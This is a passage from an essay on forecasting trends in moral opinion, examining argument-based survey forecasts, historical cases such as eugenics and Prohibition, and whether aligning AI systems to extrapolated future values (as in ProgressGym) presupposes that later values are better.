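change in *l* = *ds*[(1 − *l*)*p* − (1 − *a*)*l*(1 − *p*)]

change in *c* = *ds*(*p* − *c*).

Here *d* is the chance of hearing an argument, *s* is the chance that it persuades, and *a* is the size of the argument advantage, from 0 to 1. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and half of each group holds the opinion. In the first step, the share of liberals holding it rises by 0.125*ds*, while the share of conservatives doesn't change. *p* is then larger than *c*, so conservatives start to follow. *A cultural evolution theory for contemporary polarization trends in moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2024) uses this to explain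 why the two groups often seem to follow similar S-curves at different times, moving apart and then coming back together.

This model can't produce both the 38-point rise in support for the death penalty from 1966 to 1994 and the 31-point fall since. Its arguments are fixed, so apart from some adjustment at the start it can move an opinion in only one direction. The researchers respond that the effects of court decisions and other events fade, while those of arguments persist. That may be true, but the events' effects would have taken 28 years to fade, and most people who want a moral forecast want it for a shorter period.

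### The one forecast made in advance

All of these results explain trends that had already happened. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) registered predictions for 102 opinions before the next General Social Survey results came out.

To measure argument advantage, the researchers gave people a fixed list of arguments and asked which ones applied to each side of an issue. For each argument about harm, violence, fairness or liberty, they took the share of people who said it applied to one side and subtracted the share who said it applied to the other. They then averaged these differences. If 60% thought an argument about unfair treatment supported allowing something and 20% thought it supported a ban, that argument would contribute a difference of +0.4 to the average.

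They then compared three forecasts. The baseline keeps each opinion at its latest level. The other two add a constant drift *c* per unit of time *τ* on the S-curve's scale:

logit(*y*_later) = logit(*y*_now) + *cτ*, where logit(*y*) = ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)].

With a drift of 0.05 a year, an opinion at 50% reaches 60% after eight years, while one at 90% reaches only 93%. The trend forecast estimates *c* from each question's own history. The argument forecast sets *c* = *α* + *β* × (argument advantage), with the same *α* and *β* for every question.

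| Forecast | Error, no change | Error, trend | Error, arguments | Improvement, trend | Improvement, arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2018 | 44.9 | 27.8 | 19.9 | 38% | 56% |
| 2012 to 2018 | 44.7 | 27.8 | 25.1 | 38% | 44% |
| 2014 to 2018 | 22.9 | 18.3 | 15.5 | 20% | 32% |
| 2016 to 2018 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 24% | 26% |
| 2018 to 2021 | 32.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 9% | 9% |

Only the last row is a real forecast. The others are back-tests on 63 questions, and they use argument ratings that people gave years after the starting dates. By then, one side had largely won the argument over gay rights, for example, which could have influenced which arguments came to mind. The ratings hardly depend on the rater's age, sex or opinion, which is reassuring, but Strimling and colleagues acknowledge in their later paper that nobody has directly tested whether the ratings stay the same over time.

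In the real forecast, on 60 questions, the argument method beat the baseline by a small but statistically significant margin, with a typical error of about 5.4 points compared with 5.7. The questions included both series above. On the death penalty, the argument method missed by 5.8 points and the baseline by 6.9. On interracial marriage, the squared error was 1.9 for the argument method and 5.5 for the baseline.

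Because of the pandemic, the survey switched from in-person interviews to a web questionnaire, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. If the people who answered were more liberal than those who didn't, the survey would show some of the change that the theory predicts even if nobody had changed their mind.

The argument method predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of the questions, compared with 60% for the trends. Strimling and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% expected from guessing. A harder baseline to beat would be the rule that the liberal side always gains. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, a later paper on the theory's assumptions, describes American opinion on moral issues as having moved in the liberal direction with only a few exceptions. Until someone makes that comparison, it isn't clear how much of the 68% comes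 from measuring arguments. The 60 questions also belong to only 21 themes, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests.

Registered predictions for later years, up to 2030, are public, so anyone can check them against surveys from those years. These checks should be more informative than the 2021 result, because the method did better over longer periods in the back-tests.

### Whether it works in other countries

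Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling tested the theory in the United States and Britain in *Opinion Trends on Moral Issues* (2022). On the 27 issues with data from both countries, opinion changed in almost the same way. Strimling and colleagues' 2025 study covered 33 issues in 94 societies, using international surveys that began in the 1980s. An issue's argument advantage correlated at 0.63 with its worldwide rate of change (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.83), so it accounted for about 40% of the differences between issues in that rate. For arguments from loyalty, authority and purity, the correlation was −0.65. Opinion also moved faster in societies where people rely more on harm and fairness.

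The theory's clearest wrong prediction was about whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. People rated the arguments as strongly in favour, but support fell. The researchers suggest that rising migration had changed the situation people were judging, a kind of change the theory doesn't account for. A less prominent wrong prediction was about whether parents may beat their children. The arguments are against it, but acceptance rose somewhat in the 35 countries with data.

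This is fairly impressive for such a simple theory, although the study has the same weakness as the American back-tests. All the argument ratings are recent, and they come from 965 people in the United States and Greece. Strimling, quoted in Nautilus, adds that good arguments only have an effect if people are discussing the issue. The theory may therefore be of little use for countries where the government decides what people can discuss.

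Forecasting from a cause still has advantages over extending a curve. It works for questions pollsters have only just begun to ask, and it gives some idea of when to distrust the forecast, for instance when the facts under dispute are changing. A curve fitted to the death penalty figures for 1936 and 1966 doesn't show why support fell or what might reverse the fall. But a cause helps only if it continues to operate. Neither method can forecast opinion about something nobody has thought of yet, which is also a problem for ProgressGym.

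### One history, with breaks and reversals

Moral forecasts are harder to test than weather forecasts, which can be checked against thousands of separate days. There is only one human history, and its parts influence one another. The 94 societies in the 2025 study are not independent tests, because their people watch the same films and their governments join the same international organisations and copy one another's laws. Strimling and colleagues mention a rival explanation, world society theory, in which states adopt the norms of a global elite to gain legitimacy and local opinion may follow. If that is right, the agreement between countries partly reflects copying, and a shift in the elite's norms could change the direction of many national trends at once.

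Sudden events also make moral trends hard to forecast. Between the 2018 and 2021 surveys, a police officer murdered George Floyd and a mob attacked the United States Capitol. On free speech for people who advocate military rule, the argument method's squared error was 160.8, worse than the baseline's 128.2. When Strimling and colleagues removed 14 questions connected with these events, the method's improvement on the baseline rose from 9% to 26%, and it got the direction right 76% of the time. They had not planned this analysis, and a forecaster in 2018 could not have known which questions to leave out.

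Some moral trends reverse after decades. The American campaign against alcohol began in the early nineteenth century, won its first statewide ban in Maine in 1851, and put Prohibition into the Constitution in 1919. Anyone extending the trend in 1919 would have expected the ban to last, particularly since repeal needed the approval of three quarters of the states. Repeal came in 1933, after years of smuggling and gang violence and during a depression that made the lost tax revenue hard to bear.

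It is less clear how far moral opinion reversed. John D. Rockefeller Jr., a lifelong teetotaller who had given money to the prohibition campaign, publicly backed repeal in 1932 because he thought the law had done more harm than good, though his view of drinking had apparently not changed. Forecasts of laws and forecasts of moral judgements can therefore differ, so a test has to specify which it is scoring.

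Turning points are also hard to recognise while they are happening. When a long liberal trend in American views on sex and marriage seemed to be slowing, Gallup said it didn't know whether this was a temporary dip or the start of a lasting change.

### Forecasts that alter what they predict

A published forecast can also change the outcome. If people read that most of the country will soon accept assisted dying, some may join what looks like the winning side, and opponents may start to organise.

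In 1954, the economist Herbert Simon showed that, under fairly mild conditions, a pollster who knows how people will react to a published forecast can still choose one that comes true. Suppose support would be 60% without any forecast, and publishing a forecast *f* changes it to 60 + *k*(*f* − 50). The forecast that comes true is about 61% if *k* is 0.1, 70% if *k* is 0.5, and 100% if *k* is 0.8.

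The larger *k* is, the more the forecast measures the forecaster's influence rather than what people would have thought anyway. An opinion poll probably has a small *k*, but an AI system that millions of people consult, and that a company has trained on predicted values, could have a much larger one. Researchers can partly avoid this problem in a test by keeping the forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, but a forecast meant to guide an AI system can't stay sealed.

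### Values that attract and values that drift

Even a successful ten-year forecast doesn't show what kind of process produces the trend. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, outlines a test over much longer periods. He imagines a society's values as 26 numbers between −1 and +1, such as +0.8 for strong support of racial equality. These numbers change at random under the random walk theory, but tend towards the best values under the arc of history theory. If the arc of history theory is right, the record should contain what Schwitzgebel calls magnetic values and directional trends.

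A magnetic value attracts societies from wherever they start and is hard to leave. With a directional trend, societies move the same way, but there may be no particular point at which they settle. Ignoring random noise, the two can be written as

magnetic: *v*_next = *v* + *k*(*v*\* − *v*)

directional: *v*_next = *v* + *d*.

Suppose the magnetic value *v*\* is 0.5. A society at −0.6 will move up and one at 0.9 will move down, whereas a positive drift *d* would move both up. To distinguish a magnet from a drift, a researcher therefore needs societies on both sides of the supposed magnet. If all of them start below it, they rise in either case, and only a slowdown near the magnet would be evidence for it. Even a slowdown is hard to interpret in polls, because any rise in approval has to slow as it nears 100%.

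Schwitzgebel allows that a random walk could have some inertia within a culture for decades or even centuries, so forty years of steady polling trends can't rule one out. The similar trends in 94 societies are better evidence against a random walk, but only to the extent that those societies weren't copying one another. Schwitzgebel suggests surveying many cultures over several centuries or millennia, but concedes that this would be hard to do well. Polls cover almost none of that time, so researchers would have to rely on texts, with the gaps and changes of genre that distort the historical corpora.

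### A forecasting test for period-only models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have used a language model trained only on text from a past period to forecast later moral opinion. Developers have tested such models on later events, and Yakura and colleagues compared talkie's answers with later polls, but neither was an attempt at a forecast. A general model can't be tested this way because its training data includes the outcomes.

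The Ranke-4B family, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, would suit the purpose. Gallup's polls began in the mid-1930s, so a forecast made from 1946 could draw on about a decade of results. The test should use every moral question that Gallup had asked by 1946 and later repeated in nearly the same words, whether or not opinion changed. The researchers would set the target dates by rule, such as choosing the polls closest to 1956, 1966 and 1996, and register the prompts and methods before running anything. The death penalty would qualify, and it would be hard to forecast because support fell and later rose.

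There are at least two ways to forecast moral change. One is to give every model in the family each question as an unfinished sentence, record the probability of approving and disapproving answers, and extrapolate the change from the 1913 model to the 1946 one. The other is to prompt the 1946 model to continue an essay dated that year about what people will think in 1966. This might only reproduce predictions that writers made at the time, though it would be interesting to know how accurate those were.

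The researchers would score forecasts of the level of support by squared error and compare them with the persistence baseline, the trend in the early polls, and the rule that the liberal side gains. For the direction, each forecast should be a probability *p* that support will rise. The Brier score is (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if support rises and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if support rises and 0.49 if it falls, while a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. The researchers would need to use the base models and search the training text for later documents, since a model that had read a few leaked pages about the 1960s could appear to have foresight.

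A period-only model could also help with the weakness in Strimling's back-tests. Researchers could prompt the 1946 model for reasons on each side of a question, sort the reasons into categories such as harm, fairness and authority, and calculate the argument advantage from the sorted reasons. The ratings would then come from text written before the change they are supposed to predict.

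## Whether extrapolating a moral trend assumes that it is progress

Suppose a model trained on text up to 1946 passed such a test by correctly forecasting that most Americans would approve of interracial marriage by 1997 and that 80% would favour the death penalty in 1994. The two forecasts would be equally accurate, yet many people who welcome the first change regret the second. A company that trained its chatbot on the predicted values would have trained it to support both interracial marriage and the death penalty.

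The reasoning behind such a decision has three steps:

1. Opinion has been moving towards approval of some practice.
2. The movement will continue, so at a later date most people will approve.
3. An AI system should therefore treat the practice as acceptable now.

The third step, about what an AI system should do, doesn't follow from the first two, which are about what people believe. This is a clear case of what David Hume complained about in 1740, that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. The argument needs a further premise, such as that people's future opinions are more likely to be right than their current ones. That may be true, but measuring a trend can't establish it.

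Forecasting a moral trend doesn't require assuming that it is progress. A hospital may want to know whether the public will accept assisted dying in ten years, and so may a campaigner who hopes to prevent it. Danaher (2020), in *The Mechanics of Moral Change*, asks whether people can anticipate moral revolutions, meaning changes in social beliefs and practices, as distinct from changes in moral truth "if such a thing exists". The philosopher Jeroen Hopster grants that one can treat the study of future values as a value-neutral tool whose only aim is to anticipate them. Forecasters still make choices that reflect their own values, such as which questions to ask, but they don't have to assume that the future will be wiser than the present. Adopting the forecast values, as progress alignment proposes for AI systems, does require something like this assumption.

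### Whether ProgressGym is value-neutral

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as "strictly value-neutral", with no prior assumption about the direction of moral progress. In the same paper, they define moral progress as improvement in moral beliefs and practices, such as the abolition of slavery. A method that aims at improvement can be value-neutral only if "neutral" means just that nobody wrote a list of correct values into it.

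Two details of the benchmark seem to conflict with the claim, but the first is only a badly named measurement convention. In the questionnaire, the researchers call the answer that raises a model's score the "progressively-inclined" one. That answer seems to be whichever one favours the value being measured, even though the name suggests a political bias. In the published example about loyalty, the first choice is to agree that being a team player matters more than expressing oneself, which few people would call progressive. Any scale also needs a high end, and an AI does well by scoring close to the historical models rather than by scoring high.

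The same defence is much weaker for the prediction score. An AI scores higher for resembling later centuries, and Qiu and colleagues call this score a "measure of progress". For the task in which the AI also influences people, they say it reflects progress "as opposed to backwardness". If they had called it a measure of resemblance to later centuries, it would be an ordinary forecasting score. The formula would also work with the nine historical models in reverse order, and an AI would then score highest for resembling the thirteenth century. In a version with ten-year steps that ended in the Germany of 1940, it would score highest for Nazi values. ProgressGym therefore makes no assumption about which values are right, but calling its score a measure of progress assumes that later values are better. This assumption has practical consequences once developers train a real system to score well.

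The researchers also present neutrality as a safeguard against misuse, but it's hard to see how that would work. A government could assemble a corpus in which writers become steadily more obedient, and a method that is neutral about direction would extend that trend.

Qiu and colleagues give another reason for aligning AI to predicted values, without mentioning improvement. They say it removes the AI's "locking effect", because the AI then interacts with people based on what their values would have been without its influence. Aiming only to avoid holding people back is more modest and has some appeal. But an AI that expresses predicted opinions still influences people by pushing them towards the prediction. And anyone who wants to protect the course that opinion would have taken by itself must think that course is worth protecting, which was doubtful in 1930.

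### Eugenics as a test case

In 1907 Indiana became the first American state to pass a law for sterilising people it considered unfit to have children, and by the early 1930s more than two dozen states had such laws. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927 by eight votes to one. By then hundreds of American college courses covered eugenics, and its supporters included biologists, clergymen, socialists, conservatives and campaigners for birth control. Many of them saw it as a humane and scientific reform that would spare future children from suffering.

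An AI system that extended educated American opinion from 1900 to 1930 could therefore have endorsed compulsory sterilisation. Suppose historical models for 1900, 1915 and 1930 answered no, no and yes when asked whether the state may sterilise people in its asylums. ProgressGym's straight-line method would then add three copies of "yes" to the training data for the next step. Nobody has run this experiment, and the result would depend on the corpus, because eugenics had educated opponents too. G. K. Chesterton published a book against it in 1922, and Pope Pius XI condemned it on 31 December 1930. But the method has no way to give a minority view extra weight when that view is right.

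Accurate forecasting would not necessarily have stopped an AI from endorsing eugenics, because the result depends on the date being forecast. A perfect forecast for 1935 would probably have shown support for sterilisation, while one for 1985 would have shown opposition, since opinion turned against eugenics after the Second World War. Nobody can choose between those dates without already knowing which opinion is better. The turn against eugenics was also in large part a reaction to what the Nazis did, which no trend up to 1930 could have reflected.

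Using longer trends can reduce the effect of short-lived moral errors, but some errors last for centuries. ProgressGym's steps are centuries, so a movement that flourished for forty years would partly average out, which might have helped with eugenics. It would not have helped with the slave trade. Slave ships took fewer than 300,000 people from Africa in the sixteenth century and about 6.5 million in the eighteenth. These figures describe a practice rather than opinion, but someone in 1780 who extrapolated from three centuries of growing trade, and of laws that protected it, would have been very unlikely to predict abolition.

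### Following every trend or choosing among them

Developers who want to align an AI system with moral trends have to decide which ones it should follow. If it follows all of them, it will inherit errors like eugenics. To pick out only the good ones, the developers need a moral standard that they hold for reasons independent of the trends. One could then ask why they don't align the system to that standard directly.

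They might answer that their standard is incomplete, and that a trend adds some evidence, like a witness who is right a little more often than chance. This is a reasonable answer, and Bayes' rule shows what it assumes. Let *g* be the probability that a change for the better would catch on, and *b* the probability that a change for the worse would. When a change does catch on,

odds that it is good = earlier odds that it is good × *g*/*b*.

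| Chance that a good change catches on (*g*) | Chance that a bad change catches on (*b*) | Confidence that the change is good, before it spreads | Confidence after it spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10% | 14% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 50% | 40% |

Even if good changes are clearly more likely to spread than bad ones, someone who starts out 90% sure that sterilisation is wrong should still be 86% sure after it becomes popular. If bad changes spread more easily, a change's popularity is evidence against it.

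Estimating *g* and *b* is difficult. Someone would have to sort past changes into good and bad and count how many of each caught on, and an American professor in 1930 might have classed eugenics as good. Schwitzgebel imagines a sceptic who objects that people who accept the mainstream views of their time will find those views more correct than earlier ones, which is nearly true by definition. Someone who grew up with the values of a Virginia plantation would have thought later generations had gone wrong.

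Extrapolation therefore needs a reason to think that good changes spread more easily than bad ones, and that reason can't simply be that history led to our present values.

### Convergence on liberal values as evidence of moral truth

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, offers the most direct argument. Huemer is a moral realist, meaning he thinks that there are objective moral truths and that people can know some of them. He uses "liberalism" to mean a broad outlook that recognises people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual, and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Societies have moved towards it for centuries. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery. No country was democratic by modern standards in 1800, and about half are now.

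Huemer argues that societies have become more liberal because liberal values are correct and people are gradually finding this out, much as they found out the age of the Earth. He argues that the usual rival explanations fail. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain changes such as the decline of American racism in the 1960s. Culture explains why a given person today has liberal views, but not why so many cultures moved the same way on so many issues.

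He also describes how this could happen without anyone being especially wise. At any time, a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and notice some of their society's errors, though they rarely see far beyond its views. John Locke, for example, argued for religious toleration but refused to extend it to atheists. Such people tend to argue well and to have influential jobs, so opinion shifts a little, and the next reformers start from there.

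If Huemer is right, human moral beliefs tend to become more accurate over time, which is the premise extrapolation depends on. But his argument supports this premise only for some trends. The process takes centuries, and he allows that perhaps only a small minority of moral beliefs amount to knowledge. He also favours liberal values partly because they form a coherent outlook that is plausible before anyone looks at the history, so he has a standard that is independent of the trend. Eugenics fits poorly with his account of reformers, because its promoters included many of the professors, authors and political leaders whom he expects to be less biased than other people. He could reply that later generations corrected the mistake. They did, but that would not have helped anyone extrapolating moral trends in 1930.

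Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, accepts that there was a broad shift towards liberal values, but finds it less robust than Huemer does and explains it without appealing to moral truths. Changes on different issues were connected. Opposition to slavery was entangled with opposition to racism, and oppressed groups borrowed one another's arguments. Countries also influenced each other, as when they negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at the United Nations after the Second World War. Many of them became richer, more industrial and more connected over the same period, and societies with similar problems of cooperation often arrive at similar rules.

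Huemer lists nine issues, from war to colonisation, that have all moved in the liberal direction. How surprising this is depends on whether they moved independently. If they did, and each was equally likely to move either way, the chance of all nine moving in the liberal direction would be 1 in 512. If two independent causes drove all nine, and each was equally likely to push either way, the chance would be 1 in 4.

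Hopster's best evidence is the timing of abolition. People had argued against slavery long before the nineteenth century, so if they were recognising a moral truth, it is unclear why they persuaded so few others until then. Drawing on the philosopher Nigel Pleasants, Hopster suggests that abolitionists needed a workable alternative, which wage labour provided. He adds that the people who brought about moral change were typically groups demanding their due, not the small circles of experts one would expect from Huemer's comparison with science.

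Wealth may also explain part of the shift. Huemer considers whether prosperity and security make people more liberal, and objects that the aristocrats of the past had both but oppressed everyone else. Robin Hanson's *Testing Moral Progress* contains an answer to this kind of objection. Differences between rich and poor societies needn't match differences between rich and poor people in one society. For example, rich people save more than their poorer neighbours, but rich societies don't save more than poor ones. A society could therefore become more liberal as it grew richer even if its richest members were never its most liberal. Hanson thinks that rising wealth fits the changes in values much better than the theory that the world is slowly learning moral truth. He also doubts that values have converged at all, since they may vary as much now as they did thousands of years ago.

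Hopster's explanation seems more convincing as history, although it doesn't show that liberal values are mistaken. He acknowledges in a note that antirealists, who deny that moral truths exist independently of human minds or that anyone can know them, still have to specify what makes a change progressive. His explanation is discouraging for extrapolation, because if trade and wage labour produced the trend, its continuation is mostly evidence about the economy.

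### The expanding circle, and what makes it contract

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer gives reasoning a larger role. He argues that people start by caring about their relatives and their own group. When they have to justify their conduct to others, they need reasons that don't depend on who is speaking, and it is then hard to justify caring only about their group. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may go further than they intended. A trend produced this way would deserve some trust, since there would be an argument for each step.

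But logic alone doesn't widen the moral circle. People must also judge that insiders and outsiders don't differ in any morally relevant way, and Huemer points out that this crucial judgement is a moral claim. Hopster thinks the demand for consistency explains much of the change. For instance, someone who condemns dog fighting but eats factory-farmed meat has to find a difference between the two or change their mind about one of them. But he concedes that people can also become consistent by caring about fewer others. Consistency can even support a terrible policy, as when Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1927 that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover compulsory sterilisation.

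The idea of a wider moral circle also does little to settle disputes about who belongs inside it. Taken literally, it favours including both human embryos and farm animals, but many people who want to include one would leave out the other.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), agree that greater inclusion is an important kind of progress, but argue that moral progress depends on people's circumstances and can reverse. In their account, humans evolved to narrow their concern to their own group when they notice signs of danger, such as infectious disease or hostile outsiders. Where life is safe and institutions work well, this response stays mostly inactive and a more inclusive morality can develop. Politicians can reactivate the response by convincing people that outsiders threaten them, even if the threat is imaginary.

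Qiu and colleagues cite this book when they define moral progress. If its theory is right, a past trend towards inclusion supports a forecast of more inclusion only while the favourable conditions last, and an AI trained on the trend alone would have no information about those conditions. Besides inclusion, Buchanan and Powell count it as progress when people stop condemning something harmless, such as lending money at interest. A falling curve for moral relevance could show that people had stopped condemning a practice, but someone would still have to judge whether the practice was harmless.

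### A deeper grasp of old concepts

In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), Michele Moody-Adams proposes that progress in moral belief is a deeper grasp of concepts people already have, and that progress in practice means acting on that understanding. For example, Americans in 1850 already had the concept of justice, but many refused to apply it to the people they enslaved. Moody-Adams argues that completely new moral concepts could hardly spread, and that past societies went wrong mainly because they refused to examine their practices.

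Moody-Adams's view conflicts with Qiu and colleagues' view that new concepts have been a main force behind moral progress. The word "genocide" fits either account. It was new, but people could understand it quickly because they already knew what murder and persecution were. If Moody-Adams is right, old text may be more useful for moral foresight than it seems, because it would already contain the concepts that later critics used. A researcher would look for places where writers avoided applying those concepts.

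Moody-Adams's account also suggests examining a trend by asking whether people are applying an accepted concept more fully or avoiding scrutiny. But supporters of eugenics could say that they had deepened the concept of public health by extending it to future generations. To show that they had misunderstood it, a critic would have to make ordinary moral arguments about liberty, dignity and what health is for, and the trend contributes nothing to those arguments.

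### When "progress" means "towards us"

On a relativist view, moral judgements are correct or incorrect only by the standards of some society or person. "Progress" may then mean only movement towards the speaker's own values. Retz observes in *Progress and the Scale of History* that calling a change progress ascribes value to it, which raises the question of who decides. He writes that many historians will compare changes but won't speak of progress. They have been wary since 1931, when Herbert Butterfield criticised "Whig" histories that present the past as leading comfortably to the present.

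This reading makes the familiar trends progress by definition, but it gives no reason to extrapolate them. Suppose support for some value was 0.2 a century ago, 0.5 fifty years ago and 0.8 today. Its distance from today's level shrank from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0. If the trend continues to 1.0, the distance will grow to 0.2, so movement in the same direction will count as decline.

Antirealists can have a richer idea of progress than this. Philip Kitcher, a pragmatist philosopher whom Retz quotes, thinks it "would be grotesque" to judge that the losses from abolishing slavery came anywhere near the gains. Kitcher understands progress as solving problems that people face, so it doesn't require a known destination. Hanno Sauer's *Moral Teleology* also defends moral progress, explains it by cultural evolution, and argues that realists can't account for it. Someone taking an approach like Kitcher's would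 assess a predicted change by asking which problem it solves and for whom. Supporters of sterilisation laws claimed that the laws solved a problem for taxpayers and future generations, but the laws harmed people in asylums, whom nobody had consulted.

### Weaker uses of a trend

People can also use moral trends without assuming that later values are better. The most cautious way to use the historical measurements, which also seems the best, is to examine writers' reasons when a growing number of them condemn or defend a practice. An AI system could point out the trend and explain the arguments without adopting the predicted verdict. In 1930, for example, it would have reported both the growing support for sterilisation and Chesterton's objections.

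A more ambitious proposal is to trust only changes that come about through open argument. Hopster, citing the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, notes that views on slavery, race and women changed as people who had been shut out joined the discussion, which gives some support for considering who takes part. Eugenics does badly by this standard because people in asylums had almost no voice in the debate, and the lawyer who represented Carrie Buck, the woman at the centre of the 1927 case, had served on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her. But other people debated eugenics freely in print for decades, so it would have met a looser version of the standard.

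Any version requires judging what makes an argument open. People who disagree about abortion can often agree that both sides should be heard, so openness may be easier to settle than the moral question itself. In practice, a historical corpus contains little evidence about who was afraid to object, or whether readers changed their minds because of an argument or a law.

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, extrapolates people's reasoning instead of history. An AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish they were, but only where those wishes largely agreed. Past trends could help to show how people change their minds, but they would not in themselves be a reason to continue in the same direction.

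Better knowledge would certainly have weakened the case for eugenics. Many eugenicists believed that a single recessive gene caused what they called feeble-mindedness, so that a person had to inherit two copies to be affected. If the gene's frequency is *q* and the state sterilises everyone affected, the frequency after *n* generations is

*q* / (1 + *nq*).

When 1 person in 100 is affected, the gene's frequency, *q*, is 0.1. Reducing the share of people affected to 1 in 100,000 takes about 306 generations, because most copies of the gene are in healthy carriers. The geneticist Reginald Punnett published a similar calculation in 1917 and found that it would take more than 8,000 years.

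However, some better-informed people might remain eugenicists and reply that the state should sterilise the carriers too. Ruling that out would require the idealised people to reason better about values, or to have better values, and the designer would have to decide which improvements to include. Making them kinder, for example, is a moral choice. That choice is much less specific than a list of correct opinions, which is an advantage, but it is still an independent standard.

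### What past errors imply about the present

Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues instead that almost every past society committed grave wrongs without realising it, so ours probably is too. The Romans congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams thinks it would be naive to assume that ours is the first generation to get everything right.

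The list of past wrongs again comes from present values, which may look circular, but part of the argument doesn't depend on the list. Past societies disagreed with one another about slavery, war and the position of women, so if there is one moral truth about these things, most of those societies must have been wrong, whatever that truth is. Williams assumes that there is such a truth and addresses the article mainly to fellow realists.

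A second argument doesn't depend on history. Suppose someone is 95% confident, for each of fifteen practices, that it isn't a moral catastrophe. If the fifteen are independent, the probability that at least one is a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. Williams thinks this is conservative, since a full list would be longer and some of the possible errors exclude one another. Punishments might be far too harsh or far too lenient, but not both. If all fifteen errors excluded one another, the probability would rise to 15 × 5%, or 75%. But if they all depended on the same underlying mistake, it could be as low as 5%. The argument is a good reason to take unknown errors seriously, but not a reason to put much weight on the exact figure.

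Neither argument shows which way moral views should change. On the question of who has moral standing, Williams points out that the catastrophe could be abortion or the slaughter of pigs. If neither fetuses nor pigs matter morally, it could be the pressure on women to continue unwanted pregnancies. A trend in opinion wouldn't show which of these is the actual catastrophe. Williams recommends that society treat the search for its moral errors as urgent, and that it save resources and stay flexible so it can change course quickly once it finds one.

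This supports the worry about value lock-in that motivates ProgressGym, but not the proposal to align AI with predicted values. If the prediction is wrong, or if it is accurate but the change is for the worse, a society that has entrenched the predicted values will be as hard to correct as one that has entrenched today's values.

Danaher and Hopster (2022), in *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions*, identify eight responses to the prospect that morality will change again, without endorsing any of them. The responses differ in their metaethical assumptions and in whether they concern what to do or what to believe, and which ones make sense depends heavily on how certain the change is. In an invented example, someone who is sure that in 2100 most people will condemn eating meat could stop eating it now, investigate why people will condemn it, or campaign to prevent the change.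 Which of these makes sense depends on whether the people of 2100 will have learned something or their values will only have drifted. Someone who knows only that values will change, not how, can't do any of these things but can still avoid decisions that later generations couldn't undo.
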